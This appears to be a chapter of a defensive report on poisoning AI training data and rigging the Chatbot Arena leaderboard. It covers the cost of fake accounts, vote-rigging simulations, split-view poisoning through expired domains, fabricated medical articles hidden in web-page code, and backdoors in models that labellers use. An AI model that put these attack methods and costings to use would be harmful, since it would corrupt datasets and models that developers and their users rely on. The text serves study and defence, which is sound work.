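Many websites informally rely on phone companies to verify identity. They text a code to each new user, on the assumption that few people have hundreds of phone numbers. Sellers now offer these codes on an open market. The University of Cambridge runs an index that tracks their daily prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reported average prices of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.12 for Amazon. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

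For a labelling project, the cost of an attack is roughly

cost = number of accounts × (price of passing the checks + cost of the probation period).

A probation period is a stretch of work that a new account must complete before its votes count. The table applies the formula to the pool of 900 honest labellers, using the measured price of $0.10 for a phone code. The other prices are illustrative assumptions of $10 for an hour of probation worked by a person, $1 for an hour worked by software, and $50 for a borrowed or stolen identity document.

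| What each account must pass | Cost per account | 100 accounts (10% hostile) | 600 accounts (40% hostile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone code | $0.10 | $10 | $60 |
| Phone code and probation, done by software | $1.10 | $110 | $660 |
| Phone code and probation, done by hand | $10.10 | $1,010 | $6,060 |
| Identity document and probation, done by hand | $60 | $6,000 | $36,000 |

A phone code on its own offers almost no protection. Probation helps much more, but only if software can't do the probation work. It also burdens the honest labellers, whose 900 hours would be worth $9,000, more than the attacker spends on 600 accounts. If the developer pays for those hours, the attacker gets paid too and recovers the cost of probation, but without pay some honest labellers will leave.

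### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best recent measurements of how many false votes an attacker needs come from Chatbot Arena, a public website, now called LMArena, that ranks language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that model *A* beats model *B* with probability

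P(*A* beats *B*) = e^ξ(*A*) ÷ (e^ξ(*A*) + e^ξ(*B*)),

where ξ is a model's score. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

The models' names stay hidden until the visitor has voted, so an attacker first has to recognise the model they want to promote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen questions, it identified a target model more than 95% of the time.

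The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's past votes. Moving a model up one place near the top of the ranking took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to ask roughly 206,000 questions, because the site picks the models at random and the target rarely appeared. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. For example, Llama-13B rose four places with 381 votes.

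*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. The site calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by four places on average if the attacker voted only when the target appeared, and by about ten if the attacker also voted on other models. Those figures assume the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a smaller test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess, the gain averaged three to five places.

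Min and colleagues also tested three countermeasures:

- Suspending users who give the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random instead.
- A statistical test flagged users whose votes differed from the usual pattern. When the attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, the test's detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.
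- Discarding votes for a model that the existing scores gave little chance of winning still left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places at the strictest setting.

Huang and colleagues proposed publishing slightly wrong scores to catch attackers who imitate normal voting. Someone who copies the public ranking would then vote differently from ordinary users. Adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to detect but made the ranking less accurate.

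They also put the attacker's costs into a formula:

cost = (*N* ÷ *m*, rounded up) × price per account + *N* × price per action + cost of the classifier,

where *N* is the number of actions and *m* is the number that the site allows each account. Building the classifier cost them about $440. If the site allowed 100 questions per account and each account cost $0.10, the 206,000 questions would require 2,060 accounts and add only $206. But if the site refused to count repeated questions, the attacker would need a new question and a new classifier each time, at about $2.20 per action by the researchers' estimate. The bill would then exceed $450,000. This defence would not work against an attacker who can recognise a model from a hidden watermark in its text.

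All these attacks were simulated. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already limited use and had some protection against bots, and it was adding logins during their collaboration.

### From rankings to training data

Leaderboard votes can become training data. LMArena has published more than 100,000 of them, and a developer could use each one as a preference between two answers. But the number of votes that moves a model up a ranking does not predict how many would change the behaviour of a model trained on them.

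A large crowd may protect a ranking more than it protects a trained model. Using the published votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that held for the site's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, the same rise would take about 100,000 rigged votes. By contrast, the success of Hilel and colleagues' attack on chatbot ratings depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned ratings, and 100 were enough to shift the model's choice between two given answers.

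Hilel and colleagues found that answers to open questions were harder to poison. The false statements about the invented animal and the stock market did not appear even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. With a limit of ten ratings per account, an attacker would need 500 accounts to submit 5,000 ratings, which would cost $50 at $0.10 per account.

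Only some defences against vote rigging also protect training data. Anything that makes it harder to create an account or cast a vote works just as well. Tests for users who favour one model don't work, because an attacker who wants to change a future model's behaviour would favour a certain kind of answer, whichever model wrote it. This attacker doesn't need to identify the models either. Each visitor writes their own question and judges the answers alone, so the attacker can choose the subject and nobody outvotes them.

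An attacker may not need to vote dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues added votes only on questions that suited the target model, without changing the preferences. Adding votes on questions in Hungarian raised Reka-core from 33rd place to 18th. In training data, many sincere votes on one subject could similarly give that subject too much influence. The researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. That stops an attacker from gaining influence by repeating one kind of question, but it gives a handful of votes in a small group as much weight as thousands in a large one.

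### Making false accounts expensive

The most direct defence is to ask contributors for an identity document. This raises the price of an account from a few cents to whatever it costs to borrow, steal or forge an identity, and it lets the developer ban a person instead of an account. However, a check at sign-up does not prove who uses the account later. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop that offers TikTok accounts in bulk, including some labelled as already verified under a real name.

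Identity checks also change who contributes. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identification, and others can't safely attach their name to an opinion about religion, sexuality or their government. The checks may therefore exclude the people whose views the dataset most lacked. Those who stay may answer more cautiously, and Huang and colleagues warn that users could behave differently on Chatbot Arena once they are no longer anonymous. The developer also has to protect personal records that could identify every contributor if they leaked.

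Proof of personhood is meant to avoid some of this by showing that an account belongs to a human with no other account, without revealing who the human is. In one design, an issuer checks a person once, face to face or with a biometric scan, and gives them a digital credential. The credential lets them open one account on each website, and cryptography keeps the websites from linking those accounts. An attacker then needs a different person for every account. But contributors have to trust the issuer, which is the kind of authority Douceur argued is needed, and some will refuse a biometric scan. People can also sell or rent out their credentials, and stronger anonymity makes this harder to detect.

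Two systems from the 2000s, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, use records of who vouches for whom. An attacker can create any number of false accounts and link them to each other, but each link to an honest account requires deceiving a real person. The false accounts therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilGuard follows one chain of links from the newcomer and another from an account that is already trusted, and accepts the newcomer if the chains meet. Chains that start inside the false cluster seldom leave it. Douceur had objected to vouching because the vouchers may be fake. These systems limit the damage by tying the number of accepted fakes to the number of people deceived. In a simulated network of a million users, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 false accounts for each link between the false cluster and an honest account, and SybilLimit accepted about ten.

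If each link to an honest person admits ten fake accounts, an attacker would have to deceive 60 people to get 600 accounts into the pool. That's a real obstacle only if people vouch just for those they know well and refuse requests from strangers. Most labelling platforms would have to build this network of vouching from scratch. It would shut out honest newcomers who know nobody on the platform, and it would show the developer a great deal about who knows whom.

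A developer can give a new account little weight and increase it as the account builds a good record, which requires no identity documents. A rule that ignores votes from accounts less than six months old delays an attacker by only six months, even if they have 600 accounts, because the accounts can all age at the same time. The attacker can also buy old accounts. Requiring work is better than requiring age, as long as software cannot do the work, because the attacker must repeat it for each account. Either rule leaves honest newcomers with little influence at first, which is a problem if a project wants to reach people it has previously missed. Hostile workers can also build a good record by answering honestly on items they don't care about.

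Finally, the developer can cap each account's share of the data, though how much this helps depends on the price of an account. If accounts cost $0.10 each, lowering the cap from 100 ratings to ten means an attacker must spend $50 on accounts, rather than $5, to submit 5,000 false ratings. At $60 each, the cost rises from $3,000 to $30,000. Caps also discard honest work. In OpenAssistant, a few very active volunteers wrote much of the dataset, and a strict cap would have removed many of their messages.

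### Real people working together

None of these checks stops collusion between separate people, because each participant has a genuine document, one account and perhaps a long record of good work. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) models a company that pays people to give misleading feedback on a competitor's AI system, for example by repeatedly liking its worst output. The competitor trains its next model on outputs that users liked, so the feedback gradually moves the system away from what its real users want. In the paper's experiments, even small, targeted manipulations had this effect.

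Recruiting people costs more than opening accounts. At $20 per person, 600 recruits would cost $12,000, and any one of them could expose the scheme. An attacker with enough money may accept that risk. Huang and colleagues considered it almost unfeasible to stop someone who hires many users to vote.

A developer can still limit the influence an attacker can buy. Random assignment works against paid recruits as it does against other hostile labellers. The developer can also invite contributors at random from a large population instead of letting people sign up, much as courts select jurors, so that the attacker has to find and bribe people after they are selected. Keeping votes secret makes bribery less attractive because the buyer can't easily check that a recruit voted as promised, although a recruit could send a screenshot. The developer can also look for groups of accounts that make the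 same unusual mistakes, but people who share a minority opinion will look much the same.

### Different people, same AI model

Labellers can lose their independence without intending to cheat, because many now use language models for the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing answers written by a language model. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed them.

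This counts researchers who noticed the problem, not workers who used a model. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simone Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for paid research, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The true figure could be higher, since some people will not admit using them.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to a vote, assuming that workers use models for labels as often as for written answers. Suppose that 34% of the labellers copy the answer of the same model and the rest make independent mistakes on 10% of items. On an item that the model gets wrong, each label is wrong with probability

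0.34 + 0.66 · 0.10 = 0.406,

and a majority of five is wrong 33% of the time. On items that the model gets right, the majority is wrong only 0.3% of the time. If the model is wrong on 2% of items, the overall error rate comes to about 0.9%, the same as with no model at all. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would notice nothing, but most of the remaining errors are now the model's.

An attacker who can plant a fault in a popular model could therefore influence many labellers who use it, without opening an account or paying anyone. The fault might be a backdoor that makes the model approve any text containing a certain phrase. The labellers would pass every identity check, and their dataset could carry the fault into a model trained on it.

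Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 had noticed an AI-like style and 28 had noticed workers finishing unusually fast. Only 14 mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers, the sign most relevant to whether the answers are independent. Five had used automatic detectors, and six kept suspected AI answers in their data without any special treatment.

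Common precautions have limits too. Warning workers not to use a model may give them the idea, and they can get around a block on copying and pasting by retyping the text. In labelling tasks, a developer can add test items that popular models are known to get wrong and look for workers who repeat the models' mistakes. The developer has to renew these items as models change, and a worker who repeats only one or two of the mistakes may have made them unaided.

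## How curation keeps malicious data out

An attacker with 600 accounts gains nothing if a curator rejects everything malicious they submit. A developer using curated data has to ask how the curators decide what to reject, and whether they can keep doing so as the dataset grows. Developers can choose from four main procedures and often use more than one.

| Procedure | What goes in | Who decides | Which attacker it stops | How far it scales |
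| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Text that known authors write to order | The authors and their editor | Anyone the developer has not hired | Thousands of items, at a high price for each |
| Listing sources | Everything from approved publishers, sites or archives | The curator, once per source, and then the source's own editors | Anyone who can only publish elsewhere | Many millions of documents |
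| Reading every item | Items that a reviewer has approved | The reviewers | Anyone whose poison a reader would recognise | Tens of thousands of short items for a small team |
| Automatic filtering | Items that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) accepts | Whoever trained the classifier and set its threshold | Anyone whose poison resembles what the classifier rejects | Almost any size |

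Commissioning data gives the developer the most control. If an author needs 15 minutes for each example and earns $40 an hour, 10,000 fine-tuning examples cost $100,000. At the same rate, ten million documents would cost $100 million and take about 1,400 people a year to write, so the method suits fine-tuning much better than pretraining.

Curation keeps malicious data out only if the developer knows the authors well, since an attacker can apply to be one. But if 100 authors write 100 examples each, a hostile author controls only 1% of the dataset. The developer can also record who wrote each example, and remove all of an author's work if any of it turns out to be malicious.

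### A comic strip as a training set

*Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so each sentence comes labelled as good or bad behaviour. Frazier and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 to train and test their program for recognising acceptable behaviour, using half for each. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that the program could not learn to look for the names.

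At ten seconds per sentence, one person can read the whole corpus in under four hours. To poison it from outside, an attacker would have had to get a bad lesson past the editors of a children's magazine years before anyone used the strip as training data.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* why they prefer the comic strip to larger collections. Text scraped from the web carries the biases of online communities. Crowdsourced text has similar problems, and its writers are often not experts. The strip's writers set out to teach children how to behave, and each strip teaches one particular lesson, which should give a model a clearer signal than a large, noisy dataset. The researchers contrast this with Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements using material from forums such as Reddit. They are concerned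 with quality and bias rather than sabotage, so the protection against attackers is a side effect of the publisher's control over the strip.

The corpus is tiny and narrow, however. Twenty-three years of strips produced about 60 sentences a year, whereas SCRUPLES, a dataset drawn from Reddit, has 32,000 anecdotes with moral judgements attached. The best of Frazier and colleagues' programs was right on about 91% of unseen sentences from the strip. Without further training, it was right on 74% of plot events from *Plotto* and 65% of science-fiction summaries. *Plotto* includes situations that schoolboys seldom face, such as forging a friend's signature to escape debt. Training on some labelled examples from the new stories raised accuracy to 84% and 87%, but those labels came from crowd workers.

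Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the strip teaches Western, and specifically American, values. The labels are also coarse. In one example, a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera, and apologises. The sentence has only one label, although breaking the camera was wrong and admitting it was right.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried to add detail by labelling the principle behind each action, such as being responsible. They hired 150 crowd workers to label 400 examples from a list of 27 principles, with three workers per example. Several principles often fitted the same action, so the workers' agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the 819 examples that had pictures, asking it five times about each. Human reviewers checked 100 random examples and accepted at least one of the model's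 two suggested principles 93% of the time, and both 61% of the time.

The publisher still supplies the strip's own labels, but anyone who uses the principle labels also has to trust GPT-4o and the crowd workers who described the pictures for it. A small curated dataset tends to lose some of its protection this way when researchers try to make it more useful.

### Admitting whole sources

A list of approved sources scales well because one decision can admit millions of documents. The curator relies on each source's own editors, so the protection covers only text those editors control. A newspaper may check its articles carefully but let anyone comment below them. If the list admits the newspaper's whole site, it also admits planted comments of the kind discussed earlier. A careful curator therefore lists the parts of a site that a crawler may collect.

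The list also excludes much harmless text. *Active Annotation in Evaluating the Credibility of Web-Based Medical Information* describes a collection of 247 medical articles for lay readers. Researchers asked doctors about the false beliefs encountered in practice, turned the answers into web searches and chose articles by hand. Only 31 of the 247, or 12.6%, came from sites certified by HON, a scheme that vets health websites. A rule that admitted only certified sites would have discarded the other 216, which included advertisements for supplements but also articles from the BBC and *The New York Times*. The searches targeted subjects that attract rumours, so the share of certified pages may differ for medicine in general.

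Large datasets often mix edited and unedited sources. The Pile, an open dataset that many developers have used for language models, includes papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, alongside pages from Common Crawl. According to AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company that summarised a study of the dataset, 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from vulnerable parts such as Common Crawl. Dropping those parts would shut out attackers who can only publish a web page, but it would also remove roughly a quarter of the medical material.

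Editors do not guarantee accuracy either. TechSpot, a technology news site, noted in its report on the same study that PubMed contains treatments and tests that medicine has since abandoned. A model can learn from these even though nobody planted them.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack through the unprotected parts of The Pile and trained models on the result to measure the effect. According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentioned these 60 topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing false articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with these articles, then tried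 smaller proportions.

The lowest dose was 0.001% of all training tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles cost $5 and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this dose. Models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes, so the increase, which is modest but worrying for an attack that cost $5, is the better measure of the attack's effect.

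If medical documents are of average length and make up 4.5% of the dataset, poison that is 0.001% of the whole dataset is about 0.022% of the medical text, and a larger share of the text about vaccines. The false articles needed no trigger, so their share of the text on the subject probably mattered more than their number. The researchers also scaled the attack by share, estimating that an attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

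Testing the finished models did not expose the attack, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Changing the prompt and training the models further on instructions did not repair them, according to TechSpot.

What did catch most of the harm was a check on the models' answers. The program picked out medical phrases in an answer and looked for them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. It flagged any phrase that matched no accepted relationship. Alber and colleagues report that it caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful items caught, with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

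F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

With a recall of 91.9%, an F1 of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was false.

This check doesn't change the training data or the model, so the harmful answers return if someone runs the model without it. A developer could screen training text the same way, but false alarms would then remove accurate text, especially new findings that the graph doesn't yet contain. The graph is itself a curated dataset, which specialists have built for medicine over many years. Few other subjects have anything comparable, and for political opinions it is hard to see what the accepted relationships would be.

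### Reading and sampling

A large AI company could afford to check a dataset of 10 million documents by having people read all of it. At one minute per document, this would take about 167,000 hours, or 93 people working for a year, and cost $3.3 million at $20 an hour. Pretraining datasets are usually larger. The largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. Reading them all would take about 2,400 people working for a year.

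A minute is also a short time to judge whether a text is true. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial on fine-tuning data for health care, advises removing every sample with harmful content and counts both invented and distorted facts as misinformation. A reviewer can recognise an insult at once, but a specialist may need half an hour to disprove an invented study.

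Reviewers should also read the text that the crawler extracted, not the page in a browser. NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where one of Alber's co-authors works, describes a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Alber's team showed that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but a human visitor would not see it.

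Since reading everything is so expensive, a developer may read a random sample instead. Suppose that *N* documents include *m* poisoned ones and that reviewers recognise a share *d* of the poison they read. If the sample is a small part of the whole, the number of documents they must read for a 95% chance of recognising at least one poisoned document is about

*n* = 3*N* ÷ (*m* · *d*).

If 250 documents in a dataset of 10 million are poisoned, one document in 40,000 is poisoned. Reviewers who accept a one-in-twenty chance of finding nothing have to read about 3 times 40,000, or 120,000 documents, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. This takes 2,000 hours at a minute per document and assumes they recognise every poisoned document they see. If they recognise only one in five, they have to read 600,000 documents, which takes 10,000 hours. A more typical spot check of 1,000 documents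 would have a 2.5% chance of including a poisoned one.

If reviewers are perfect and a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the sample they need to read is always about 1.2% of the dataset. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, that is 120 examples, or two hours' work. Sampling is therefore a reasonable test for a small dataset. It is a poor one for a pretraining corpus, because reviewers have to read far more documents while the attacker needs only the same number of poisoned ones.

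Reviewing a sample of the dataset can reveal an attack, but it removes only the poisoned documents that the reviewers find. If they find one of 250, the other 249 stay in the dataset until somebody looks for them. The developer can search for documents with the same odd phrase, website or account, but this helps less if the attacker has varied all three.

False labels are harder to find than false text because honest people disagree about labels. Frazier and colleagues asked 20 people to label sentences from *Goofus and Gallant*, and the answers matched the strip's own labels 81.8% of the time. A reviewer who disagreed with the strip as often would question the labels on about 250 of the 1,387 sentences, and could easily miss ten among them that an attacker had reversed.

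### What a filter has to catch

An automatic filter can examine every document, so its weakness is accuracy rather than cost. If an attacker inserts *m* poisoned documents and the filter has recall *r*, the number that survive is

*m* · (1 − *r*).

A filter with 90% recall would let through 25 of 250 malicious documents, probably too few to create the backdoor in those experiments, since even 100 did not work reliably. But if the attacker inserts 2,500 documents, 250 get through. Against 25,000, the filter would need 99% recall to bring the number down to 250. An attacker who can generate text automatically can easily produce the extra documents, but placing them on other people's websites takes more effort and increases the chance that someone notices.

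False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned documents and also flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Deleting them all removes only about 1% of the data. If the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, reviewers can read the flagged documents in about 1,670 hours, at one minute each. Even if they recognise only one in five poisoned documents, they should find about 45. In a random sample of the same size, they would find at least one no more than half the time.

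These figures assume a filter that recognises the poison. Most filters in use look for other things, such as poor writing, repetition or the wrong language. Two measurements from 2026, both mentioned earlier, show how much difference that makes. One tested the Dolma 3 filters on pages with planted comments, and the other tested the StarCoder2 filters on Poison Fountain's code. The table applies the measured rates to 250 poisoned documents. Its last column assumes that the developer replaces the discarded text with more from the same sources, where poison is equally common.

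| Filters | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Left of 250 | Left after refilling the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3, web pages | 94.5% | 92.8% | 14 | 191 |
| StarCoder2, code | 6.4% | 5.0% | 234 | 246 |

The Dolma 3 filters remove a large share of the poison, but they also remove nearly as large a share of the clean text. A developer who needs a dataset of a certain size therefore has to collect about 14 times as many pages, and the extra pages bring back most of the poison that the filters removed. A filter protects a dataset of fixed size only to the extent that it removes poison more often than clean text.

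A filter can do better when the poison lowers the quality it measures. In the *POISONBENCH* experiments, keeping only the tenth of the preference data that a filter rated highest reversed more than four fifths of the loss in helpfulness. By contrast, when Draganov and colleagues deleted every answer that openly favoured their target, the bias still reached the new model through answers that looked harmless. A filter's recall figure therefore means little without a description of the attack.

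### Adding good text instead of removing bad

An older proposal avoids the need to find the poison at all. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, left the harmful examples in place and added improved versions of ordinary ones. They had noticed that a chat model with safety training finds safe answers to dangerous questions more predictable than harmful answers. They measured this by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

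perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. The researchers reasoned that training on low-perplexity answers would strengthen the model's existing preference for safe ones, even if the answers had nothing to do with safety. They produced such answers in a loop:

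1. Take a question and its answer from the ordinary data, and have a language model rewrite the answer several times with different settings for randomness.
2. Discard versions that are much less readable or helpful than the original.
3. Keep the three versions with the lowest perplexity and rewrite those.
4. Stop after five rounds.

In a crowdsourced dataset with 5% harmful examples, adding an equal amount of rewritten text reduced the attack's success rate by 71%. The method has an advantage over a filter because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the attack. But it works by influencing the model's general behaviour, and it was tested against a general attack that made models answer dangerous requests. The rewritten answers would contain no examples of an attacker's secret trigger, so there is little reason to expect the same protection against a backdoor. The developer also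 needs a model that already has sound safety training, because the method uses that model's preferences to choose which versions to keep.

### What curation costs

The most visible drawback of curation is that it discards data. *Plotto* contained 1,462 plot events, and Frazier and colleagues removed the racist and misogynistic ones, which left 900 for the crowd to label. For the science-fiction stories, they selected 800 events by hand from 4,592 sentences. The rules on disagreement then removed about two fifths of what remained in each set. Most of what they discarded was not malicious. This loss hardly matters for a test set, but it can matter for a training set, because a model trained on less text usually learns less.

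Selection also changes what the remaining data covers. Frazier and colleagues had good reasons to remove the racist events from *Plotto*, but their program was meant to recognise unacceptable behaviour, and without those events the test could not show whether it would recognise racism. The same problem arises whenever curators delete bad examples that they could have usefully labelled instead. A model trained on medical data without any false claims about vaccines learns what is true but gets no practice in answering a patient who has heard those claims.

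Curators' preferences also have more influence on a small dataset than on a large one. Frazier and colleagues left out strips from before 1995 because ideas of good behaviour had changed since the 1940s. This was sensible, but a different cutoff year would have given the model a somewhat different standard of behaviour. The editors of *Highlights* had already decided what counts as good behaviour, and the 20 adults in the labelling test disagreed with them in one in five judgements. Those adults could have outvoted the editors in a crowd-generated dataset, but the curated corpus keeps the editors' answers, even for a model whose users live in countries where the magazine has never been sold.

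A developer can reduce this problem by appointing curators from different countries and professions and publishing the rules they follow. Outsiders can then object to a rule even if they can't change the dataset. But a larger panel costs more, and if each item needs only one approval, it also gives an attacker more chances to find a curator who will let a poisoned example through. Requiring two approvals prevents a single curator from admitting a poisoned example, but it doubles the reading and makes the selection more conservative, because either curator can exclude an item that the other would have kept.

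## What a careful curator still misses

Poisoned data can get past curators who are honest and read carefully. The data can change after they approve it, each item can be harmless on its own, or the text can come from a language model that someone has already poisoned. More reading helps against only some of these attacks.

### When the page changes after approval

Many image datasets contain no images. LAION-400M, a public dataset for training models that connect pictures with words, is a list of 408 million web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them. Maintainers publish lists because storing billions of pictures is expensive and distributing copies may breach privacy or copyright. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They call the attack split-view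 poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. It works as follows:

1. The curator, or a program working for the curator, finds a harmless picture and adds its address and caption to the list.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the name expires.
3. The attacker buys the name and puts a different picture at the old address.
4. A developer downloads everything on the list and receives the attacker's picture with the original caption.

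In August 2022, the team checked which domain names had expired and which of those were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets they examined.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | An attacker could buy for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
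| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before its release.

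The attacker can't change the captions, so they have to buy domain names whose pictures already have suitable ones. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of attempts, and made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90%.

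The attack affects only developers who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To count such downloads, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack by searching for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

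A more careful review before publication would not have stopped this attack, because the pictures were harmless at the time. The developer needs a way to tell whether the downloaded picture is the one the curator approved.

### Checking that nothing has changed

A curator can use a cryptographic hash to detect whether a picture has changed since it was approved. The hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. A common version, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a code of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital letter, the code begins 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different. The curator adds the hash of each approved picture to the list. The developer's software recalculates the hash after downloading the picture and discards the picture if the two codes differ. An attacker who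 owns the domain can still serve a different picture, but the software will discard it.

A hash check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly. A website that shrinks a picture to save space, crops it or saves it in another format changes the file, and therefore its hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the surviving pictures, although the team had found no sign of an attack on that dataset.

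A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so a check that allows for harmless changes can also accept malicious ones.

Further review can recover some of the discarded data. A curator could look at each changed picture for ten seconds and record a new hash for the harmless ones. For 1.8 million pictures, this would take 5,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. It is much less realistic for the largest lists. By August 2022, nine months after LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its pictures had changed by the team's measure of visual similarity. Reviewing them all would take roughly 500,000 hours and cost $10 million.

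Hashes work only if they cover the right data and somebody checks them. The maintainers of LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en, at first published hashes of the addresses and captions, which did nothing to protect the pictures. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub did have hashes of the pictures, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found only one per dataset that could check them.

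The list also needs protection, since an attacker who can replace it can replace the hashes too. A maintainer can guard against this by signing each release. Software calculates a hash of the whole list and combines it with a secret key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. If an outsider changes even one address, verification fails. A dishonest maintainer can still sign a bad list, and guarding against that requires records that bind the curators.

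### An edit just before the snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit can still end up in training data. Developers usually train on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If an attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer undoes it ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

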